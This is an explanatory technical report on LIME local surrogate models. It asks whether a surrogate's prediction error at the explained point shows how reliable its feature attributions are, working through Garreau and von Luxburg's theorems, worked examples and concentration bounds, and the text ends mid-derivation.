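# Does a local surrogate's prediction error show how reliable its feature attributions are?

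## What is a local surrogate, and what is its error at the explained point?

In machine learning, a local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. The complex model, called f or "the model" from here on, might be a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, and nobody can tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular output. An analyst can still feed it many variations of the input, record the outputs, and fit the surrogate, usually a linear regression, to the results. The regression's coefficients then serve as feature attributions, which are numbers that represent each feature's share in the prediction.

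A surrogate makes its own prediction at the input being explained, and this prediction often differs from the model's output. In 2020 Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg suggested that the difference may indicate how reliable the surrogate's feature attributions are. Checking it takes almost no extra computation, because both values are available once the surrogate has been built. To judge whether the check works, we need to consider how the surrogate is built and which of several meanings of "reliable" we have in mind.

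### How LIME fits a surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs nothing from the model except its outputs for chosen inputs. LIME starts from one input, the explained point ξ, which could be a sentence, a photograph or a row in a table of patients.

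LIME rewrites this input as features that are either present (1) or absent (0). In a text, each word is a feature. In an image, the features are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and "absent" means that LIME has painted the patch grey. For tables, the Python package lime by default cuts each numerical column into bins at the quartiles, and a feature is 1 when a sample falls into the same bin as the explained point. The explained point therefore has a 1 in every position. The surrogate uses only these ones and zeros, though the model itself may use other quantities, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

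To sample around a text, LIME then keeps a random number of randomly chosen words and passes each shortened text to the model. For tabular data, the Python package draws 5,000 samples by default. It draws numerical values from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, though the user can centre it on the explained point instead. Many of the default samples are far from the explained point. According to the vignette of the R package lime, a port of the Python package, only the weighting of the samples then makes the analysis local.

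That weighting uses a kernel, a function that turns distance into a weight. Sample xᵢ receives the weight

πᵢ = exp(−D(ξ, xᵢ)² / σ²),

where D is a distance, for instance the cosine distance between two texts. The weight is 1 at the explained point and falls towards 0 further out. The bandwidth σ, also known as the kernel width, sets how quickly it falls. With the weights in place, LIME looks for the intercept b and the coefficients wⱼ that minimise

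Σᵢ πᵢ · ( f(xᵢ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ².

Here i indexes the samples and j the features, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if sample i contains feature j. The first sum is a weighted least-squares loss, in which an error on a close sample adds more to the loss than an equal error on a distant one. The intercept b is the surrogate's prediction when every feature is absent, as in an empty text. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their linear surrogate without an intercept, but the Python package fits one. The last term is a ridge penalty of strength λ, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero and makes the fit more stable when samples are few or features overlap. The Python and R packages both use ridge regression by default, whereas the 2016 paper used plain least squares at this stage.

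A regression on two hundred words would be no easier to read than the model, so the user also sets K, the number of features to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and then refitted the coefficients of the chosen features. By default, the Python package adds features one at a time if K is at most 6. Otherwise, it fits a regression on all features and keeps the K with the largest weights. The output is a short list of features, sorted by the size of their coefficients.

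For raw numerical features, some implementations of local surrogates report the coefficient as the attribution, and others report the coefficient times the feature's value. The two are equal for present/absent features. The R package iml plots the product because a negative coefficient still raises the prediction when the feature's value is also negative. The coefficient and the product can also differ greatly in size. *fit*, a MathWorks documentation page for the MATLAB version of LIME, explains a prediction of fuel consumption for a car with 130 horsepower. The coefficient of horsepower is about −0.000035, and the product is about −0.0046 miles per gallon. Horsepower still tops the chart despite these small values, because the chart only ranks the features.

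The bandwidth is the most troublesome setting. In the *LIME* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from in the Python package's default, which is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. He fits three surrogates with different bandwidths at the same input of a one-feature model and shows that changing the bandwidth can reverse the explanation. He knows of no good way to choose a bandwidth, so he recommends trying several and checking whether the explanations make sense.

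Molnar also works through a text example, in which a decision tree gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. Of the five shortened versions he lists, the two that keep "channel!" score 0.99 and the three that lack it score 0.17. No other word affects the output, and LIME gives every other word it lists a weight of zero. The weight for "channel!" is 6.18, which is the change in log-odds, ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.17/0.83); a change in probability could be at most 1. A surrogate may therefore use a different scale from the model's reported output, and anyone comparing the two predictions must first put them on the same scale. The original LIME package fits a regression to the probabilities, while ELI5's *LIME*, the documentation of an alternative Python implementation, describes a default surrogate that is itself a classifier.

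### Two errors of one fit

The point error of the finished surrogate g is g(ξ) − f(ξ), the surrogate's prediction at the explained point minus the model's output there. Because the explained point has a 1 in every position, g(ξ) is the intercept plus the sum of all the coefficients.

The neighbourhood error is the weighted average of the squared differences between g and f over the samples, with weights πᵢ. Dividing this error by the weighted variance of the model's outputs and subtracting the result from one gives R². An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every sample, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than a constant. Writers use "fidelity" for closeness at the explained point and for closeness over the neighbourhood, so it helps to check which one they mean.

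To illustrate the difference, we can explain a logical AND of two binary features, which outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, at the point (1,1). We fit the surrogate without a ridge penalty to the four possible feature combinations, each sampled once and weighted equally.

Because the samples are balanced, the slope for the first feature is the average output when the feature is present, 1/2, minus the average when it is absent, 0. The second slope is also 1/2 by symmetry. A least-squares fit with an intercept passes through the averages, which are 1/2 for each feature and 1/4 for the output. The intercept is therefore 1/4 − (1/2)(1/2) − (1/2)(1/2) = −1/4.

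| Features present | Model | Surrogate | Surrogate minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither (0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| first only (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| second only (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| both (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

The point error is the bottom right entry, −1/4. The neighbourhood error is the mean of the squared entries in the whole column, 1/16. The model's outputs have variance 3/16, so R² is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3.

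In this fit the squared point error equals the neighbourhood error only because equal weights on these four samples make all the misses the same size. If each absent feature instead halves a sample's weight, (1,1) has weight 1, the two middle rows have 1/2 each and (0,0) has 1/4. (With Euclidean distance, the kernel above does this at a bandwidth of about 1.2.) The slopes then rise to 2/3, the intercept falls to −4/9, and the surrogate predicts 8/9 at the explained point. The point error is now −1/9, with square 1/81, while the neighbourhood error is 4/81, four times as large. R² rises to 4/5. The surrogate fits the explained point better than before but fits (0,0) worse, missing it by 4/9.

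Changing the units of the model's output changes both errors but not R². If the model's output were a percentage instead of a probability, the original point error would be −25 and the neighbourhood error 625, but R² would still be 2/3. A point error means little unless we know the range over which the model's output varies.

The −1/4 is misfit, the part of the error that remains even with infinitely many samples, because a sum of two separate contributions cannot reproduce an AND. Ribeiro and colleagues give a starker example: if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, no selection of present and absent patches can explain it, because every patch has that tone. Real runs add sampling noise, the part of the error that changes from run to run and shrinks with more samples. Suppose that LIME drew eight equally weighted samples at random from the four combinations. One run might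 contain (1,1) once, (1,0) and (0,1) twice each, and (0,0) three times. Both slopes would then be 5/14, about 0.36, and the point error would be −3/7. Another run with the counts of (1,1) and (0,0) swapped would give slopes of 9/14, about 0.64, and a point error of −1/7.

The settings of the fit also affect the attributions and the point error. With the original four samples and a ridge penalty of λ = 1, both slopes shrink to 1/4, the intercept becomes 0, and the surrogate predicts 1/2 at the explained point. Without the penalty but with K = 1, one feature drops out, the other keeps its slope of 1/2, and the prediction is again 1/2. The point error is −1/2 in both cases, although the attributions are quite different. The penalty has such a large effect only because the sample is tiny. With 5,000 samples in the same proportions, the same λ would change the slopes by less than a thousandth.

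### Three senses of "reliable"

An attribution can be reliable in the sense of being *reproducible*, meaning that running the procedure again on the same input gives the same numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) addresses when to trust an explanation by examining the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. Repeating the run tests reproducibility directly, but it takes time. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree forest, but around ten minutes to explain one from the image network Inception. A diagnostic that needs only one run is appealing partly because it avoids this extra time.

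An attribution can also be *accurate*, meaning close to some stated target. The target might be the model's gradient at the explained point (the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in each feature), or the coefficients that LIME would give with infinitely many samples. The lecture slides *Local Explanations*, from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, distinguish this sense from the previous one. They define a trustworthy explanation as one that is both accurate about the model's inner workings and robust, and they use "explanation uncertainty" for changes in the explanation when the process is repeated. Their definition of robustness also includes similar explanations for similar inputs, which is a stricter requirement than reproducibility because a rerun uses the same input.

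Lastly, an attribution can be *predictive*, meaning that it predicts how the model's output will change if someone changes the feature. One of the method's inventors uses attributions this way in an April 2016 blog post, also titled *LIME*. In his example, a random forest gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. He reports that removing both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

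In the AND model, the same slopes are reliable in some of these senses and unreliable in others. With the four combinations as a fixed sample, the slopes of 1/2 are exactly reproducible. They are also exactly accurate if the target is the average effect of adding a feature over both states of the other one, because that effect is 0 when the other feature is absent and 1 when it is present. But at the explained point, removing one feature takes the model from 1 to 0, twice the drop that the slope implies. Removing both features also takes the model from 1 to 0, and the two slopes together predict that drop exactly. The point error is −1/4 in all these cases. Anyone who claims that a point error of this size is a good or a bad sign therefore has to specify the kind of reliability they mean, along with the target if they mean accuracy or the change if they mean prediction.

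### What the software prints

The common LIME packages report both errors, or the numbers needed to compute them. The Python package lime returns the intercept, the coefficients, an R² score and the surrogate's prediction at the explained point. It prints that prediction only if the user turns on the "verbose" option, which is off by default. The documentation defines these numbers but gives no advice about them.

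In the manual for the R package lime, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty list the output columns, which include the surrogate's prediction, intercept and R², along with the model's own prediction and, for a classifier, the probability of the label. No column contains the error at the explained point, but a user can get it by subtracting one column from another. The manual's authors describe R² as the quality of the model used for the explanation. In the package's change log, the developers wrote that all plots now show the fit so that users can assess "the quality of the explanation". The manual's wording is safer, because a good fit is not obviously the same as a good explanation.

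MATLAB gives the most prominence to the error at the explained point. MathWorks' *lime* documents that the plot of an explanation shows the model's prediction and the surrogate's prediction together, and the listed properties of the result do not include an R². For regression, the user can subtract one prediction from the other. For classification with a linear surrogate, the comparison is cruder because the surrogate only returns whether it agrees with the model's class. If the model's class is A and the surrogate disagrees, the plot shows "Not A" whether the surrogate missed narrowly or by a wide margin.

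MathWorks also tells users what to do when the surrogate and the model disagree. In its example, the model gives a company the credit rating B and the surrogate does not, so MathWorks suggests trying a smaller kernel width. If the predictions still differ, perhaps because the input is an outlier or lies near a decision boundary, the user can generate the samples locally, increase their number or change the distance measure. MathWorks thus treats the disagreement as a problem with the settings, and does not tell users how far to trust the coefficients once the predictions agree.

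Other guides base their advice on fit over the neighbourhood, as Ribeiro and colleagues originally proposed. They conceded that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even locally, and suggested estimating faithfulness on the samples and showing it to the user. Molnar counts it among LIME's strengths that fidelity gives a good idea of how reliable the surrogate is in the neighbourhood, but he also warns that repeated sampling can produce different explanations, which makes them hard to trust. These remarks are compatible because fidelity measures how well the surrogate matches the model, not whether the explanation is reproducible, but a hurried reader could assume that good fidelity resolves the concern about reproducibility. The guide to PiML, another Python toolkit, repeats the warning about resampling and leaves the rest to the user's judgment.

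ELI5's developers write that users should not trust an explanation if the surrogate predicts the model's outputs poorly. They add that a high score is not enough to justify trust either, because the samples may be too uniform to test anything, or the weights may be concentrated on a region too small to be interesting.

That last caveat applies to MathWorks' advice to narrow the kernel. In the AND example, narrowing it drives the point error towards zero and both slopes towards 1. Slopes of 1 correctly give the effect of removing one feature, but they overstate the effect of removing both by a factor of two. The original slopes gave the effect of removing both exactly, even though the point error was −1/4.

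## Where does the idea come from, and what does the theorem behind it prove?

Judging a surrogate by its errors is an older idea than the 2020 suggestion. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating the fit on the samples. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, recommends measuring the mean squared error of a LIME surrogate around the explained point, around the model's closest decision boundary and over a whole data set. These measures all average over many inputs. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) instead looks at the error at a single input, the explained point.

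They wanted to know whether LIME gives sensible answers when the right answer is obvious, and were not looking for a diagnostic. So they worked out what it does to a linear model, where the slopes show what each feature does. A method that gets those slopes wrong would be hard to trust with a neural network. The analysis produced exact formulas for the limit coefficients, the ones LIME would report with infinitely many samples, and, as a by-product, a formula for the surrogate's prediction at the explained point.

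### The version of LIME in the theorem

The theorem covers a simplified version of tabular LIME, the variant for numerical columns. Garreau and von Luxburg assume that the features are independent and that feature j follows a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σ shared by all features. From here on, σ is this standard deviation and ν is the bandwidth. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the quartile cuts between the four bins are at −0.674, 0 and 0.674.

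To create a sample, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from the part of the normal curve inside that bin. All four bins are equally probable under the curve, so the result is the same as drawing from the whole normal distribution. Sample xᵢ then receives the weight

πᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − ξ‖² / (2ν²)),

where ‖xᵢ − ξ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the sample and the explained point. By default, the Python package measures the distance between the rows of ones and zeros instead. Garreau and von Luxburg expected the two distances to behave alike.

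LIME fits the surrogate to the usual ones and zeros by weighted least squares, with an intercept but no ridge penalty or feature selection. The model being explained is f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, where d is the number of features and the slope aⱼ is the model's gradient for feature j.

LIME cannot copy these slopes directly. The model's output changes steadily with each feature, but the surrogate approximates each feature's effect with a single step between two levels, one inside the bin and one outside.

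### The limit coefficients

If we multiply the normal curve of the samples by their weights, we get a narrower normal curve, whose mean μ̃ⱼ lies between the data mean and the explained point:

μ̃ⱼ = (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ) / (ν² + σ²)

σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

(The 2020 paper prints the second expression as σ̃ rather than σ̃². Its own lemma on Gaussian integrals requires the square, and anyone who recomputes the examples below will need it too.)

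Let qⱼ₋ and qⱼ₊ be the lower and upper edges of the bin that contains ξⱼ, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The theorem uses two more quantities:

αⱼ = Φ((qⱼ₊ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃) − Φ((qⱼ₋ − μ̃ⱼ)/σ̃)

θⱼ = (σ̃/√(2π)) · [exp(−(qⱼ₊ − μ̃ⱼ)²/(2σ̃²)) − exp(−(qⱼ₋ − μ̃ⱼ)²/(2σ̃²))]

αⱼ is the share of the total weight that lies inside the bin. θⱼ compares the height of the weighted curve at the two edges of the bin. It is negative if the curve is higher at the lower edge, and zero if both heights are equal.

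Theorem 3.1 then gives the limit coefficients βⱼ and the limit intercept β₀:

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

β₀ = f(μ̃) + Σⱼ aⱼθⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)

The theorem also bounds the sampling noise. With probability at least 1 − η, the coefficients fitted to n samples lie within a distance proportional to √(log(1/η)/n) of these limits, because the averages in the least-squares formula concentrate around their expected values.

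The formula for βⱼ becomes easier to read if we rearrange it. A normal curve cut off at two edges is called a truncated normal distribution, and the standard formula for its mean gives μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ for the part inside the bin. The mean of the part outside is μ̃ⱼ + θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ). The first mean minus the second is −θⱼ/(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)), so

βⱼ = aⱼ · (weighted mean of feature j inside the bin − weighted mean outside it).

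The coefficient is therefore how much higher the model's output is, on average, when the feature is in its present bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg find some of the theorem's results encouraging. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for its feature, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. With enough samples, the explanation does not switch from one feature to another between runs. In the terms used earlier, the attributions are reproducible, and they are accurate if the target is the limit coefficients.

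LIME's coefficients are less accurate as estimates of the gradient, because the factor between slope and coefficient differs from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg simulated a model with ten features that uses only two of them, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. They ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1. The fitted coefficients scattered around the predicted limits, which were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and 0 for the other eight. The two slopes are equally steep, but the first coefficient is nearly three times as large as the second in magnitude. If the second slope had been −25, its coefficient would have been about −10, and the second feature would still have ranked below the first despite its steeper slope. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

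They also tested the formulas on the Boston housing data, which has 13 features. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted values over 20 runs with 1,000 samples each. For a non-linear model, a kernel ridge regressor, they replaced the slopes in the formulas with estimated gradients, and the predictions still agreed roughly with LIME's output.

### The corollary and the remark

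The surrogate's prediction at the explained point is the intercept plus all the coefficients, and the formulas above add up to

g(ξ) → f(μ̃) − Σⱼ aⱼθⱼ/αⱼ.

By Corollary 3.1, the surrogate's prediction is close to this value with high probability, with the same kind of bound as in the theorem. The corollary is labeled "local error of the surrogate model", but it does not include the model's own output f(ξ), so we still have to subtract f(ξ) to get the point error.

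Right after the corollary, Garreau and von Luxburg note that tabular LIME is meant to provide interpretability, not a very accurate model, and write that the error can be seen as "a hint about how reliable the interpretation might be". This report's question is about that remark, which they neither prove nor argue for. They give no threshold above which an error should cause concern, and they don't say whether "reliable" means reproducible, accurate or predictive. None of their simulations tests whether surrogates with larger point errors have worse coefficients.

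The formulas do let us check the remark for linear models, because they give both the coefficients and the error.

### What the point error measures when the model is linear

The mean inside the bin, which we can call mⱼ, is μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ. The same expression is hidden in the corollary. Because f is linear, f(μ̃) − Σⱼ aⱼθⱼ/αⱼ is simply f(m), the model's output at the weighted mean of the bin. This is again only a rearrangement of the published result:

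g(ξ) → f(m)

g(ξ) − f(ξ) → Σⱼ aⱼ(mⱼ − ξⱼ)

With many samples, the surrogate's prediction for the explained point equals the model's output at the centre of gravity of the bin containing that point. The point error measures how far the explained point lies from that centre, with each feature's distance multiplied by the model's slope for that feature. Sampling noise disappears in the limit, so the whole error is misfit. The misfit comes entirely from the binning, because the model has no curves or interactions that a linear surrogate couldn't fit.

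This supports the remark in one respect. Suppose we move feature j out of its bin and hold the other features fixed. Averaged over the weighted values outside the bin, the model's output falls by aⱼ(ξⱼ − mean outside). The coefficient predicts a fall of aⱼ(mⱼ − mean outside). The prediction is off by aⱼ(mⱼ − ξⱼ), which is feature j's term in the point error. The point error is the sum of these errors over all features, so if the model has only one feature, it equals the error of that feature's attribution in this predictive sense.

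This guarantee applies only to an average over many replacement values, some above the bin and some below it, not to the small change that a gradient describes.

### One feature, two explained points

The model f(x) = 10x has one feature, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the data. Raising the feature by one unit raises the output by 10 at every input.

Suppose first that the explained point is ξ = 1.5 and the bandwidth is 1. The point lies in the top bin, which starts at 0.674. The weighted curve has mean 0.75 and variance 0.5, and about 54% of its weight is inside the bin. The weighted mean of the feature is 1.267 inside the bin and 0.137 outside it, so the coefficient is 10 × (1.267 − 0.137), or about 11.3. The surrogate predicts 12.7 at the explained point, where the model's output is 15, so the point error is about −2.3.

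With ξ = 0.36 and a bandwidth of about 0.26, the point lies in the bin from 0 to 0.674, and the weighted curve has its mean at 0.337, the middle of that bin. The curve is symmetric around its mean, so it has the same height at both edges of the bin, which makes θ zero and therefore the coefficient zero. According to the explanation, the model's only feature has no influence on the prediction. Yet the surrogate predicts 3.37 where the model's output is 3.6, so the point error is only about −0.23.

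The better explanation thus has a point error ten times as large as the worthless one's. Its error is still larger after adjusting for scale. The model's output has a weighted standard deviation of about 7.1 in the first neighbourhood and 2.5 in the second, so the point errors are 33% and 9% of a standard deviation. R² would show that the second surrogate is worthless, because it is constant and therefore scores 0.

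The coefficient of zero is almost correct in the predictive sense described above. Values above the bin raise the output and values below it lower the output, and these effects nearly cancel, so the average output outside the bin is 3.37, only 0.23 below the model's output at the explained point. But few people would read "no influence" to mean that increases and decreases balance out.

The point error can be misleading even when the bandwidth does not exactly equal this value. The table below applies the formulas to the same explained point, ξ = 0.36, at several bandwidths.

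| Bandwidth ν | Coefficient | Surrogate's prediction | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 3.26 | −0.34 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | −0.36 | 3.43 | −0.17 |
| 0.1 | −2.02 | 3.56 | −0.04 |

As the bandwidth shrinks, the point error steadily approaches zero, while the coefficient falls to zero and then turns negative. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the surrogate matches the model almost perfectly at the explained point, but its coefficient has the wrong sign. Tuning the bandwidth to minimise the point error would therefore select the worst explanation in the table. The sign changes because the explained point is slightly nearer to the upper edge of its bin than to the lower one. With a narrow kernel, most of the weight outside the bin is therefore just above that edge, where the model's output is higher.

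### When a feature can vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the general condition for a coefficient to vanish although the model uses the feature. In terms of the midpoint of the bin, their critical bandwidth is

ν² = σ² · (ξⱼ − midpoint) / (midpoint − μⱼ).

The right-hand side has to be positive, so the midpoint must lie between the data mean and the explained point. With quartile bins and normal data, this rules out the two outer bins, which extend to infinity and have no midpoint, and the inner half of each middle bin. About 24% of a feature's values remain, and for each of them some bandwidth below σ makes the feature's attribution zero.

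Repeating the simulation of f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with a bandwidth of 0.53 instead of 1 demonstrated the effect. The second feature's coefficient, previously about −4.1, disappeared. The first feature's coefficient stayed non-zero, so the bandwidth was not too small for LIME to work at all. A user would have seen one relevant feature and nine irrelevant ones, and could not have told the second feature from the eight that the model ignores.

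The point error does not reliably reveal this failure. A feature vanishes when the weighted mean inside its bin is at the midpoint, and its term in the point error is then the slope times the distance from the explained point to the midpoint. This distance can be arbitrarily small. If the explained point is just beyond the midpoint, the critical bandwidth is very small, and at that bandwidth the feature adds almost nothing to the error.

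### Several features and the simulated errors

With more than one feature, the terms of the point error can also cancel. Suppose that both features of f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ have the value 1.5, with the same data distribution and bandwidth as in the first example. The coefficients are then 11.3 and −11.3, and the features contribute −2.3 and +2.3 to the point error, which is therefore zero. If we change only the sign of the second slope, so that the model is 10x₁ + 10x₂, both coefficients become 11.3 and the point error becomes −4.7. The attributions are exactly as good or bad as before, because the ratio of each coefficient to its slope is the same.

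Garreau and von Luxburg also ran simulations in which they explained their ten-feature model 100 times and plotted a histogram of the point error, which is the surrogate's prediction minus the model's output. The errors clustered around the value that the corollary implies, well away from zero. They conclude that the point error generally stays away from zero unless some terms cancel, and that the surrogate "is not accurate in general". More samples narrow the cluster but do not move it toward zero.

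The point error is zero exactly when Σⱼ aⱼ(mⱼ − ξⱼ) = 0. This happens when the explained point lies at the weighted mean of its bin in every feature the model uses, or when the deviations offset each other. Neither is likely for an ordinary input.

This conclusion weakens the remark about the hint. A linear model is the easiest case for LIME, and the same theorem shows that LIME's coefficients are stable and pick out features the model uses. If a clearly non-zero point error were a warning sign, it would appear for nearly every prediction of every linear model. The paper's conclusion lists the unfaithful surrogate and the vanishing features as separate problems, and does not use one to detect the other.

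They acknowledged that linearity is a restrictive assumption but argued that the weights make it a local one, since distant samples hardly count. They expected the proof to extend to models with limited curvature near the explained point, if the bandwidth is not too large. They also guessed that any flaws LIME shows on linear models would get worse on complicated ones.

### What changes with LIME's default weights

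Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), removes most of the simplifications. It analyses the default Python implementation, with arbitrary bins and any model whose outputs are bounded over the range of the training data. A sample's weight now depends only on the number of features that fall into a different bin from the explained point: π = exp(−number/(2ν²)). The theory still leaves out the ridge penalty. In simulations with 5,000 samples and a large bandwidth, the package's default penalty of λ = 1 made no visible difference to the coefficients, but λ = 1,000 shrank them noticeably.

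The new theorem expresses the limit coefficients through weighted averages of the model's output. Let M be the average over all samples, and let Mⱼ be the average over the samples that share the explained point's bin for feature j. After some rearranging, the limit coefficient of feature j is Mⱼ minus the average over the samples that do not share the bin. This generalises the step height from the linear case. The surrogate's prediction at the explained point becomes

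g(ξ) → M + Σⱼ (Mⱼ − M).

We can check this with the logical AND from earlier. With equal weights, M is 1/4 and both Mⱼ are 1/2, so the prediction is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, which matches the table there.

If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, linear or not, this expression equals the model's average output over the bin. So with the default weights too, the point error is the difference between the model's output at the point and its bin average. When features interact, as in the AND, the surrogate's prediction can also differ from the bin average, and this difference adds to the first.

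For linear models, the bandwidth ν drops out of the limit coefficients, so the choice of bandwidth can no longer make a feature vanish. Each coefficient is the slope times the difference between the feature's mean in its own bin and the plain average of its means in the other bins. The change in the weights must be responsible for the difference from Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper, because the new formula contains no ν however the sampling is set up. They suspect instead that the difference is due mainly to how they sampled within the bins in that paper.

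The follow-up also shows that LIME gives the same explanation to any two inputs that share all their bins, apart from sampling noise, because the sampling and the weights now depend on the explained point only through its bins. In an experiment with a kernel ridge regressor trained on a wine data set, the explanations for two such inputs were indistinguishable. The follow-up also points out that the surrogate cannot match the model throughout a bin, because the surrogate's prediction is constant there and the model's output usually is not.

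For f(x) = 10x, with the samples in each bin drawn from the same standard normal curve as before, every input in the top bin gets a coefficient of about 16.9 and a surrogate prediction of about 12.7. The point error is 5.7 at x = 0.7, zero at x = 1.27 and −12.3 at x = 2.5. The coefficient is equally reproducible and equally close to its limit at all three inputs, so the differences in point error don't reflect any difference in reliability in these two senses. They do matter in the predictive sense, because moving the feature out of the bin changes the output much more from 2.5 than from 0.7, and a single coefficient cannot be right for both.

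A very small bandwidth remains a problem in practice. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that LIME's surrogate may degenerate as the bandwidth tends to zero, and they proposed a version that combines locality with fidelity. Garreau and von Luxburg also state in their follow-up that the coefficients go to zero in this case. For linear models without a penalty, that contradicts their own formula, which does not contain the bandwidth. The ridge penalty in the default software does shrink the coefficients to zero, because at a very small bandwidth the samples outside the bin have too little weight to offset it.

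In the top-bin example with 5,000 samples, λ = 1 and a bandwidth of 0.2, the coefficient shrinks from its correct limit of 16.9 to about 0.2. The penalty does not apply to the intercept, which rises to compensate, so the surrogate still predicts 12.7 at the explained point. The error at that point is therefore the same with either coefficient.

The choice of bins can also make features vanish from an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, each uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, at a point near the centre of the data. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients. With five bins, all ten coefficients were close to zero over 100 runs, because the point falls in the central bin, where each feature's mean equals the average of its means in the other four bins.

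In this setting, the formulas show that the number of bins affects both a feature's coefficient and how much it adds to the point error. Suppose a feature has slope 1 and value 0.5. With four bins, its bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, so the coefficient is 3.3 and the feature adds +2 to the point error. With five bins, its bin runs from −2 to 2 and has a mean of 0, so the coefficient is 0 and the feature adds only −0.5.

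## What do finite-sample bounds guarantee about the error?

The limit formulas describe a surrogate fitted to infinitely many samples, but a real run of LIME uses a few thousand at most. Concentration bounds restrict how far the two fits are likely to differ. These theorems guarantee that, for large enough n, an average over n random draws is within ε of its expected value, except with a small probability η.

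Hoeffding's inequality is the standard example. If every draw lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n draws misses its expected value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To get the share of heads within 0.1 of a coin's probability of heads with 95% certainty, we set this bound to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives 185 tosses. Getting within 0.01 takes a hundred times as many, about 18,400, while raising the certainty to 99.9% only doubles the original number. The inequality holds for every coin, so 185 tosses are always enough, but a heavily biased coin needs fewer.

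### From averages to coefficients

LIME's coefficients are not averages, but they solve a system of equations whose entries are. Write each sample as a vector zᵢ with a 1 in front for the intercept, followed by the d ones and zeros for the features. Let β̂ hold the fitted intercept and coefficients. Weighted least squares without a penalty then gives

Σ̂β̂ = Γ̂,

where Σ̂ is the average of πᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ over the samples and Γ̂ is the average of πᵢf(xᵢ)zᵢ. Each entry of Σ̂ is the weighted share of samples that contain a certain feature or pair of features. For the logical AND with equal weights, the expected values are

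Σ = [1, 1/2, 1/2; 1/2, 1/2, 1/4; 1/2, 1/4, 1/2] and Γ = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4),

with semicolons between the rows of the matrix. The solution is the familiar intercept of −1/4 and slopes of 1/2.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) both use a three-step proof that Garreau and von Luxburg developed for tabular data.

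1. Both averages settle near their expected values. A matrix version of Hoeffding's inequality shows that Σ̂ differs from Σ by t or more with probability at most 4d·exp(−nt²/(32d²)). A similar bound holds for Γ̂ if the model's outputs never exceed some number M in size.
2. Solving the equations means multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹, which can magnify small errors. The magnification is large when the samples hardly distinguish one feature from another. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that it is at most 8d·e^(1/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth.
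3. An inequality combines these results. Once Σ̂ is reasonably close to Σ, ‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ 2‖Σ⁻¹‖·‖Γ̂ − Γ‖ + 2‖Σ⁻¹‖²·‖Γ‖·‖Σ̂ − Σ‖.

Here β holds the limit coefficients, and ‖β̂ − β‖ is the length of the vector of coefficient errors.

The last term of the inequality determines how many samples the theorem requires. For images, ‖Σ⁻¹‖² contributes a factor of d²e^(2/ν²) and ‖Γ‖ a factor of √d, so Σ̂ must be accurate to within about ε/(d^2.5·e^(2/ν²)). The number of samples grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, which gives d⁵e^(4/ν²)/ε². The matrix inequality in the first step multiplies this by d², so the total is d⁷e^(4/ν²)/ε² times a logarithm.

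### From coefficients to the point error

The surrogate's prediction at the explained point is the sum of all d + 1 entries of β̂. Adding and subtracting the same sum for the limit coefficients splits the point error in two:

g(ξ) − f(ξ) = [sum of β − f(ξ)] + [sum of (β̂ − β)].

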